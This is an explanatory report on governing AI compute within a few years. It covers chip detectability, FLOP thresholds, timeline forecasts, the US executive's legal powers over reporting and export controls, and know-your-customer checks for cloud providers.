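# Governing AI computing power within a few years: cloud checks, reporting, data center monitoring, firmware and disclosure

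## What compute governance is and what short timelines rule out

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centers that supply its computing power, or "compute". Governments already do some of it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union puts extra duties on models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Both have also promised tens of billions of dollars to domestic chip factories. Researchers who favor the approach want to go further and use compute to find out who is building the most capable AI systems and to stop anything the rules forbid.

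Many of the more ambitious proposals depend on things nobody has built yet, such as chips with built-in enforcement features or an international inspectorate with the right to enter data centers. Some forecasters now expect that within one to five years AI will be able to do most AI research. If they are anywhere near right, the practical question is how much oversight is possible with today's laws, companies, buildings and chips. Quick measures are those that could take effect within about three years using what already exists. The slower alternative is hardware-based verification, which uses inspections, sensors or purpose-designed chip features to check compliance.

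### Why chips make a good handle

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), written by nineteen researchers, five of them then at OpenAI, makes the standard case for starting with compute. The case rests on four properties of compute.

Large concentrations of chips are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, with the power and cooling to run them. Most data centers run by hyperscalers (the few companies with very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) can draw more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centers of that size in 2023. Locating a data center doesn't show what runs inside it, since most mix AI with other work. An owner could also hide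 one underground or inside a factory.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can deny others their use. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on someone else's, and the holder can cut off a user's network access or power. A chip busy with one job also can't do another at the same time. Ideas are harder to control. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a published training method is just as hard to withdraw.

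Chips are also easy to count, and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, since citation counts, which are about the best available, vary by field and favour older researchers.

Finally, few firms make these chips. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics chips. A government that wants to know where new chips go therefore has only a handful of suppliers to ask.

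Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

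These are the researchers' judgements, and readers could dispute individual cells. The last column matters most for policy. A trained model is a file that thieves can steal or its owner can publish, and a single copy runs on so little hardware that nobody could reliably find every machine running one. Compute governance therefore emphasizes training, when the developer still needs many chips at once.

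Advocates of compute governance acknowledge its weaknesses. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which beat every human expert at its task with about a hundredth of the computation behind models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms and faster chips also keep lowering the cost of any given ability.

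How much that erosion matters depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from the most capable models of the time, a few rich developers will keep building them and will still need enormous amounts of compute. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the number of people who can afford that ability grows every year. The erosion is less of a problem for rules meant to last three years than for rules meant to last twenty, though AI that speeds up AI research would also speed up the erosion.

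Heim and colleagues also warn that the controls themselves could do harm. Commercial secrets could leak, regulators could end up serving the companies they oversee, and whoever allocates the chips could hold a great deal of power. Their main remedy is to exempt small-scale computing.

### Training, inference and the units

Developers train a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then turn the raw model into something useful through further training, called post-training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or take a step in a task.

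A rule that counts only the compute used in the main training run can miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of recent progress: the main training run, reinforcement learning, extra computation when a model answers, and the software that lets models act as agents. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needed far less compute than the main run, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

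Inference takes most AI compute because so many people use the models. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud arm that inference made up 90% of the company's workload. The same chips can do training or inference, so a chip count alone doesn't show which they are doing. Heim and colleagues point out that internet traffic offers a clue, because a cluster serving customers needs it constantly, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby.

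Two units do most of the work. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the speed at which chips perform them. The relation between the two is simple:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve over the run. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

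Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them average 40% of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or roughly 10^25 FLOP, which is the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. Ten times as many chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in the same 30 days, the level at which a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government.

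The order had a separate threshold for hardware. Owners had to report any single data center cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if its internal network was fast enough. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, which would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A cluster a tenth of the size would fall below the hardware threshold but still pass 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Because developers can use fewer chips for longer, regulators tend to want figures for both hardware and training compute. The chip count is enough to work out the most a cluster could do in a month, but the actual amount depends on utilisation and running time, which the operator and the developer control.

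Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. Chips can process short numbers faster than long ones, so the rating would change with the choice of number format if it didn't include bit length.

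Proposals use the same unit but disagree on where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the compute thresholds above which four proposed international agreements would prohibit training outright. These thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest in a month, while reaching the highest in the same time would take a million.

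### Short timelines

In this field, "timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. People with short timelines think AI that can do most AI research, or cause catastrophic harm, may arrive within about one to five years. Informed people's estimates differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the near end of the range of forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI.

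In an October 2026 interview, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level, would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ten months earlier, he had said it was five to ten years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and practised forecasters is far from both. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert date was 2050 (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel's definition was also demanding, requiring AI to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person would cost.

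Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since a system could replace AI researchers well before it could replace nearly all desk workers. Some also comes from timing, because the panel was surveyed months before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the report that most influenced the AI Futures forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

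Other evidence points to longer timelines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal measurements in which agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. That is quick improvement but still a long way from replacing the staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that real research work is much messier than the benchmarks behind the short forecasts, and that the gap is widening. However, Todd scored predictions made over the previous 18 months and found that underestimating progress was the more common error. Experienced forecasters underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

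The forecast dates also move quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding at an AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. Policy should not be built around any one of these years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the event comes later.

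### Why new hardware may come too late

The case against relying on new hardware is that it may arrive too late. Engineers first have to design a governance feature, such as a circuit that refuses to run above a certain scale without a licence, and test it against people paid to break it. Governments have to persuade or oblige chip designers to build it into a coming generation of chips, and factories have to make them. Even then, the new chips start out as a small share of the world's AI chips. As long as older chips can do a forbidden job by themselves, people can use them to get around a rule that works only on new ones. The rule becomes effective only as new chips come to dominate the installed stock, which takes several more years. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a feature still being designed today will come too late for the event it was meant to govern, whereas there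 is time for several generations of such chips if the median expert is right about 2050.

This argument counts against relying entirely on new chips. It is not a reason to delay designing them, because the lag begins only when the design work does. It also does not apply to oversight that needs no new chips, such as monitoring for very large training runs.

Short timelines help compute governance in one respect. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) gave a 60% chance that compute would still be centralised if AGI arrived before 2030, and expected more chip suppliers after that date. The same post gave a 70% chance that national government policy would have no strong positive effect in so short a time. Governments may therefore be too slow to govern compute during the years when it is easiest to govern.

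### Five quick measures and three tasks

There are five main candidates for quick measures. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would have cloud providers establish who rents large amounts of compute, who owns that customer and, in some versions, what the customer plans to do with it. Large cloud and data center operators would report how many chips they run, where, and how much time on them each big customer uses. Outsiders can use satellite images, building permits and power records to locate large data centers and estimate how many chips each could hold. A fourth measure would use firmware, the low-level software, normally signed by the manufacturer, that controls how a chip starts and operates. Some chips already support remote attestation, a cryptographic report that lets someone elsewhere confirm a chip's identity and the software it is running. Finally, AI developers would disclose the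 total FLOP used to build a model, which outsiders can only estimate.

Outside observers can roughly estimate the number of chips and their speed, operators can supply the hours, and only the developer reliably knows the formula's other terms. All five measures mainly provide information, and acting on it also takes legal authority.

Any regime also needs more than information. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote their July 2026 analysis with international agreements in mind, but a national rule runs into the same problems. They start from the principle that wherever there is enough compute to break the agreement, that compute must be under control. Three tasks follow from this principle.

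- **Keep monitored chips within the rules.** The regime succeeds at this when no monitored facility violates the agreement. The tools range from inspectors and cameras to, in the last resort, turning off the power.
- **Keep new chips from escaping.** Here success means that all new chips above the compute threshold end up in monitored facilities. The small number of chip makers is what makes this plausible.
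- **Find hidden capacity.** Hidden capacity is AI chips whose existence or location is unknown to those enforcing the rule. Success means finding all of it above the threshold and bringing it under monitoring.

The tasks depend on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing chips when the agreement starts, which leaves officials to search for the undeclared ones. If officials then track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they need to do that search only once, because no new chips can be hidden. Without that tracking, they would have to keep searching for newly hidden chips.

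Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility. They set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, any of which might defeat a regime before technical limits do, and how rival states would check each other's enforcement. Even without those obstacles, they expect the search for hidden computing capacity to fail first, as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

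## What the US executive can order without new legislation

All five quick measures need some legal basis. Passing a new statute could take much of the three years in which they would have to start, so a president in a hurry would rely on existing ones. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it binds private companies only where a statute gives the president power over them. The most important statutes for compute are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Export Control Reform Act. The government can also attach conditions to its contracts and the land it leases, or ask companies to cooperate.

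Congress passed none of these laws to oversee AI training, and each is only partly suited to it. The Defense Production Act covers American companies at home, but most of its provisions expire unless Congress renews them. IEEPA applies only when a foreign party is involved. The export law covers chips around the world but gives the executive little power over chips that stay in the United States.

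### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president move defense orders to the front of a factory's queue and pay for new production. Section 705 also lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, either to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a hyperscaler, but the prison term would presumably concern its executives.

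The power covers companies without defense contracts, and using it doesn't require a new executive order because a 2012 order delegated it to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, has standing rules for compulsory industry surveys. Industry surveys remain routine. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement, under its Defense Production Act heading, that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about 3D printing.

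The paperwork takes longer than the decision because the White House budget office normally has to clear any federal questionnaire that goes to ten or more companies, which can take months unless it grants emergency clearance. A permanent regulation under the act also needs at least 30 days of public comment, although an agency can issue a temporary one first if it finds the circumstances urgent.

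The bigger weakness is that the information power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. Four sections of the act are permanent, but this power is not among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It lapsed with most of the rest of the act on 30 September 2025. Congress revived the act that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026, as the updated Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. The stopgap funding law that the president signed on 2 September 2026 extended it again. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a trade association's summary of the bill, confirms that this extension lasts only as long as the funding does.

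Congress will probably reauthorize the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) also considers a further short extension into early 2027 possible. Still, the power has had four expiry dates in under fifteen months, which makes it a poor basis for regular reporting requirements. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies couldn't issue new priority-rated contracts during the 2025 lapse. They would presumably also have to stop issuing new compulsory questionnaires during a lapse.

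### The reporting duty of October 2023

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave Commerce 90 days to apply this power to AI. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report on the training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone acquiring or holding a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s had to report its location and computing power.

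Commerce more or less met the deadline. On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, especially safety test results. BIS later described this round of reporting as a pilot survey.

BIS proposed a permanent version on 11 September 2024. Companies that had crossed a threshold, or expected to within six months, would have notified BIS every quarter and then had 30 days to answer the questions it sent. The proposal kept the 10^26 and 10^20 figures but counted a cluster only if its internal network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

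BIS published neither the companies' answers nor the names of those who replied, and the act lets companies ask for confidential treatment. Given the thresholds, the companies probably had little to report. Outside estimates put few if any finished models above 10^26 FLOP before 2025, so the training reports probably dealt mostly with plans. Elon Musk's xAI announced in September 2024 that it had started up a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Whether it met the threshold for clusters depends on the number format, which the order didn't specify. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster comes to 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just under the threshold, but in 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast and well over.

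Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The proposed rule never became final. The reporting duty had lasted just under a year from the White House announcement, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

Any new attempt would raise that question again. Opponents argued that Congress wrote the act to help the military get supplies, and that a standing duty on commercial software companies is regulation presented as a survey. The best reply is that the act expressly allows studies of industrial capacity, and that Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of national defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes in its legislative history. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have also generally enforced government demands for information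 if the agency has the authority to make them, the request is reasonably specific and the answers are relevant.

A requirement to report safety tests is harder to defend, because a company could object that the government is compelling it to speak about contested matters. A one-off questionnaire about chips, locations and FLOP would be much safer legally and would supply most of the information needed for compute governance.

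### Emergency powers over foreign customers

Under IEEPA, passed in 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The law also expressly lets the president require anyone to keep records of those transactions and report them. Most US financial sanctions are based on this law. They can take effect the day the president signs them, and violators can face up to 20 years in prison.

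On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump applied the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to cloud computing. In Executive Order 13984, he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The legal basis was an emergency over foreign hacking that Barack Obama declared in 2015 and that presidents have renewed every year since. Commerce did not publish its proposal until January 2024, three years later. IEEPA would have allowed quicker action, but the order called for public notice and comment, and the subject was complicated.

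The law applies only where there is a foreign interest. It suits a rule about a Chinese laboratory renting chips in Texas, but it gives the executive almost no power over an American developer training on its own machines for American customers. A government lawyer could try to argue that the developer's foreign shareholders count as a foreign interest.

The argument for regulating AI computing power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) became harder to make on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The administration had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation, and the majority held that this word does not include a power to tax. Three of the six also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from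 Congress for steps of great economic or political importance. Customer identification rules should survive this reasoning because the statute mentions records and reports, but a licensing system for domestic training runs based on IEEPA very likely would not.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts relied on that exception, among other grounds, to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An attempt to use IEEPA to restrict the publication of model weights would face the same objection.

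### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the strongest of the three laws for compute, and it has no expiry date. It lets BIS require a licence to export chips, software or technology, or to transfer them between foreign buyers. BIS can also control chips made in Taiwan with American technology or equipment. Rules under the act are exempt from the usual notice and comment, so BIS often issues interim final rules, which take effect before it considers public comments.

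BIS can move faster still. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China now required a licence, effective immediately. It can also add a company to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping to that company. In a recent case described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times published allegations on 29 October about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company already suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies 25 days later.

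The government could have enforced the law sooner. According to the same roundup, which relies on the Times, Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Export powers depend on the administration's willingness to use them, and it can loosen controls as well as tighten them. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

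The most ambitious use of the act so far was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025 and which came closer than any other government measure to covering compute worldwide. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, while countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries fell between these groups and were each capped at roughly 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS could approve data center operators to exceed the cap, on conditions that included security measures and reporting. The rule also required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP.

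Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in the November 2026 interim final rule on remote access to chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For the eighteen months in between, the rule remained in the regulations, and exporters had only the announcement to rely on.

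Export law does not cover AI training inside the United States, because such training is not an export. It also did not cover cloud access abroad until November 2026. The legal basis of the new Remote Access Rule is open to dispute because BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time is not an export.

### Contracts, land and voluntary agreements

The government can set conditions on its purchases that it has no power to impose on companies directly. A federal agency could refuse to buy any AI model whose developer won't disclose its training compute, or any cloud service whose operator won't list its chips. This would put pressure on the hyperscalers, which all sell to the government, but a developer with few federal sales could ignore it. Trump has already used contracts to shape AI models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* cites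 his July 2025 order on "woke AI", which restricts the models agencies may buy.

Presidents who attach broad conditions to contracts usually rely on a 1949 law that calls for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts disagree about how much it allows. When Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts held that he had probably exceeded his authority, while another upheld the mandate. A condition on the product the government is buying is easier to defend than one on the contractor's whole business, so a rule about the compute used for the purchased model is fairly safe legally, while a demand for quarterly reports on every cluster the company owns is much more open to challenge.

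Leasing federal land gives the government a similar hold over fewer companies. On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for very large AI data centers, on terms that were to include security standards and an assessment of the national security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at faster permits. Most data centers stand on private land and depend on state and local permits. Where a federal permit is needed, the agency can normally impose only conditions related to the permit's purpose. A permit to build on wetlands, for example, normally could not include conditions on FLOP counts.

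The executive can make voluntary agreements with AI developers without a statute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine their major new models before and after release. Trump's Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Testing continued under the agreements, which outlasted the compulsory reporting duty. The announced terms cover access to models and joint research but not reporting of chips or training compute. Companies can also withdraw, so such agreements are weakest for the developers that most need monitoring.

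### How fast the attempts moved and how long they lasted

| Attempt | Ordered | Proposed | In force | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers (IEEPA) | 19 January 2021 | January 2024 | No final rule by the end of 2025 | Not applicable |
| Licences for A100 and H100 sales to China (export law) | No public order | No proposal | 26 August 2022, by letter | Absorbed into wider rules in October 2022 |
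| First reports by developers and cluster owners (Defense Production Act) | 30 October 2023 | No proposal | January 2024 | 20 January 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule (Defense Production Act) | 30 October 2023 | 11 September 2024 | Never | Underlying order revoked 20 January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (export law) | No public order | No proposal | Issued 13 January 2025, never enforced | Abandoned 13 May 2025, rescinded November 2026 |
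| Security terms for AI data centers on federal land | 14 January 2025 | No proposal | Never applied to a working data center | July 2025 |
| Remote Access Rule (export law) | No public order | No proposal | From publication, with 90 days for some duties | Not applicable |

The executive can act quickly when it skips the proposal stage. A survey took three months to organize and a letter took effect in a day, while attempts through ordinary rulemaking took ten months to three years just to reach a proposal.

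Whether the measures in the table lasted has depended on politics. No court struck any of them down. Most of those that failed came from an outgoing administration whose successor disagreed with them, including the Diffusion Rule, which was issued a week before the handover. Controls on sales to China, which both parties broadly support, have lasted in some form since 2022, although the H200 approvals show that their strictness varies. This dependence on politics is less of a problem for measures needed in 2027 or 2028, because an order that Trump signed in early 2027 could stand until January 2029 without a successor's agreement, though the current administration would have to want it.

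### What the executive did about frontier AI in 2026

The year's main order, Executive Order 14409 (Penti, McNicholas and Kim, *Trump AI Order*, 2026), doesn't use compute. It dates from 2 June and sets up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. Trump had pulled a nearly identical draft in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes that reversal to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days of access before release. The signed order cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026).

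The order relies on capability tests. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, had 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government early access to those. The review could therefore include a small specialist model but exclude a model trained on 10^27 FLOP that is poor at hacking. It also happens after the developer has already used the compute. This is arguably a better way to catch dangerous hacking tools than a FLOP threshold, but it gives the government no information on who is assembling enough chips to train the next model.

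The order also rules out making the review compulsory. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes its statement that nothing in that section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that companies may still feel they have little choice, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. Three days before the 60-day deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the framework was close to final but that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and how voluntary the review was.

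Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", mostly changes vocabulary, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no enforcement provision. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. If Congress adopted one, the coverage of every federal law that relies on the old definition could change. On the same day, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits.

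In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the task force as shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Naming a task force creates no power to demand reports, but the task force could ask the Commerce Department to use its existing survey power while the Defense Production Act remains in force.

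Of the year's measures, only the Remote Access Rule deals directly with compute. It covers some foreign data centers that serve Chinese and other restricted customers, but not domestic training. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

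### How a court would review a new measure

Two recent Supreme Court decisions have opposite effects on what the executive can order under existing statutes. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the 40-year-old practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This makes it harder to defend any measure that stretches old statutory terms, such as treating an hour of rented computing as an export or a commercial language model as part of the defense industry.

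The export statute, though, makes it difficult to challenge BIS's rules in court. It exempts them from the ordinary law of judicial review, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called the latter "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Companies that depend on BIS for export licences also have good commercial reasons not to sue it. The Defense Production Act gives the government less protection, because it exempts regulations from the usual rulemaking procedure but not from ordinary judicial review.

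Congress could settle several of these questions soon. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, including a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar China from buying top-end chips or using them remotely. This version would give BIS clear authority over rented chips abroad and make its controls much harder for a president to loosen. It would not require large clusters inside the United States to be reported.

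## Checking who rents computing power: know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Many AI developers rent their chips. A start-up that needs a thousand H100s for two months gets them from a hyperscaler or from one of the smaller firms, often called neoclouds, that buy chips to lease them out. The provider signs the contract, sends the invoices and can switch the machines off. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules build on this relationship.

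Janet Egan and Lennart Heim developed the idea of know-your-customer rules for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted to close a gap in export controls, which stopped a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but not from renting the same chip in another country. They also wanted the government to have some warning when anyone assembled enough compute for an unusually capable model. They thought rented compute was easier to control than sold chips, because a cloud provider can limit or suspend a customer's use at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. They proposed a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, which the government would adjust as the technology changed.

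The model for cloud know-your-customer rules is banking. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s. Since 2003 they have also had to verify each new customer's identity, and since 2018 to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Under US rules, these are anyone who holds 25% or more of the company, plus one person who runs it. Banks must also report suspicious activity to the Treasury without telling the customer.

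Banks check customers for signs of a crime, such as money laundering, but training a large AI model is legal in the United States. A know-your-customer rule for compute therefore has to specify either which customers it forbids or how much compute the government wants reported. The Commerce Department tried specifying the amount of compute in 2024 and the forbidden customers in 2026.

### The steps of a check

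No US rule yet requires every step of a full check, but banking law, the 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Rule together include them all. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 90 days.

The provider first checks a corporate customer's identity by collecting its registered name, address, contact details and means of payment and comparing them with public registers or documents. Then it works out who owns the company, following the chain upwards through any holding companies. A bank would stop at the people at the top of the chain, but export rules also depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

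The next item is the amount of compute. At 15,832 TPP each, 2,000 H100s total about 31.7 million TPP. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The Remote Access Rule uses total TPP, while a rule about training runs would use total FLOP. The customer also declares a use, such as training a language model for Indonesian banks. The provider can check this only roughly, because it normally sees the size and pattern of a job but not its content.

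The provider looks for red flags, such as a month-old company, an unrelated firm paying the bill, or an order far too big for the stated business. A red flag doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the provider must then ask more questions. BIS guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind", which means avoiding questions so they can plead ignorance later.

The provider keeps a record of all this, for five years under export rules, so that investigators can trace its dealings with the customer. It files a report if the amount of compute or the level of suspicion passes a legal threshold. If it can't resolve a red flag, it refuses the order or, for an existing customer, ends the rental.

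### The proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule that Trump's 2021 order had called for. It covered US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and the foreign firms that resell it. Each would have needed a written program for identifying customers. For every foreign customer, however small, the provider would have had to collect contact and payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. It would also have had to verify the customer's identity, identify its beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

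A second part, added by Biden's order of October 2023, dealt with AI. A provider that knew a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model with dangerous hacking abilities would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have identified the customer and estimated the size and dates of the training run. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* reproduces the definition of such a model, which mentions abilities ranging from social engineering to denial-of-service attacks but leaves the technical conditions to later guidance. Until BIS published that guidance, a provider couldn't have known exactly which runs to report.

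Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require training reports, but his own 2021 order on identity checks remained in force, so the department could still finalize those checks.

### The Remote Access Rule

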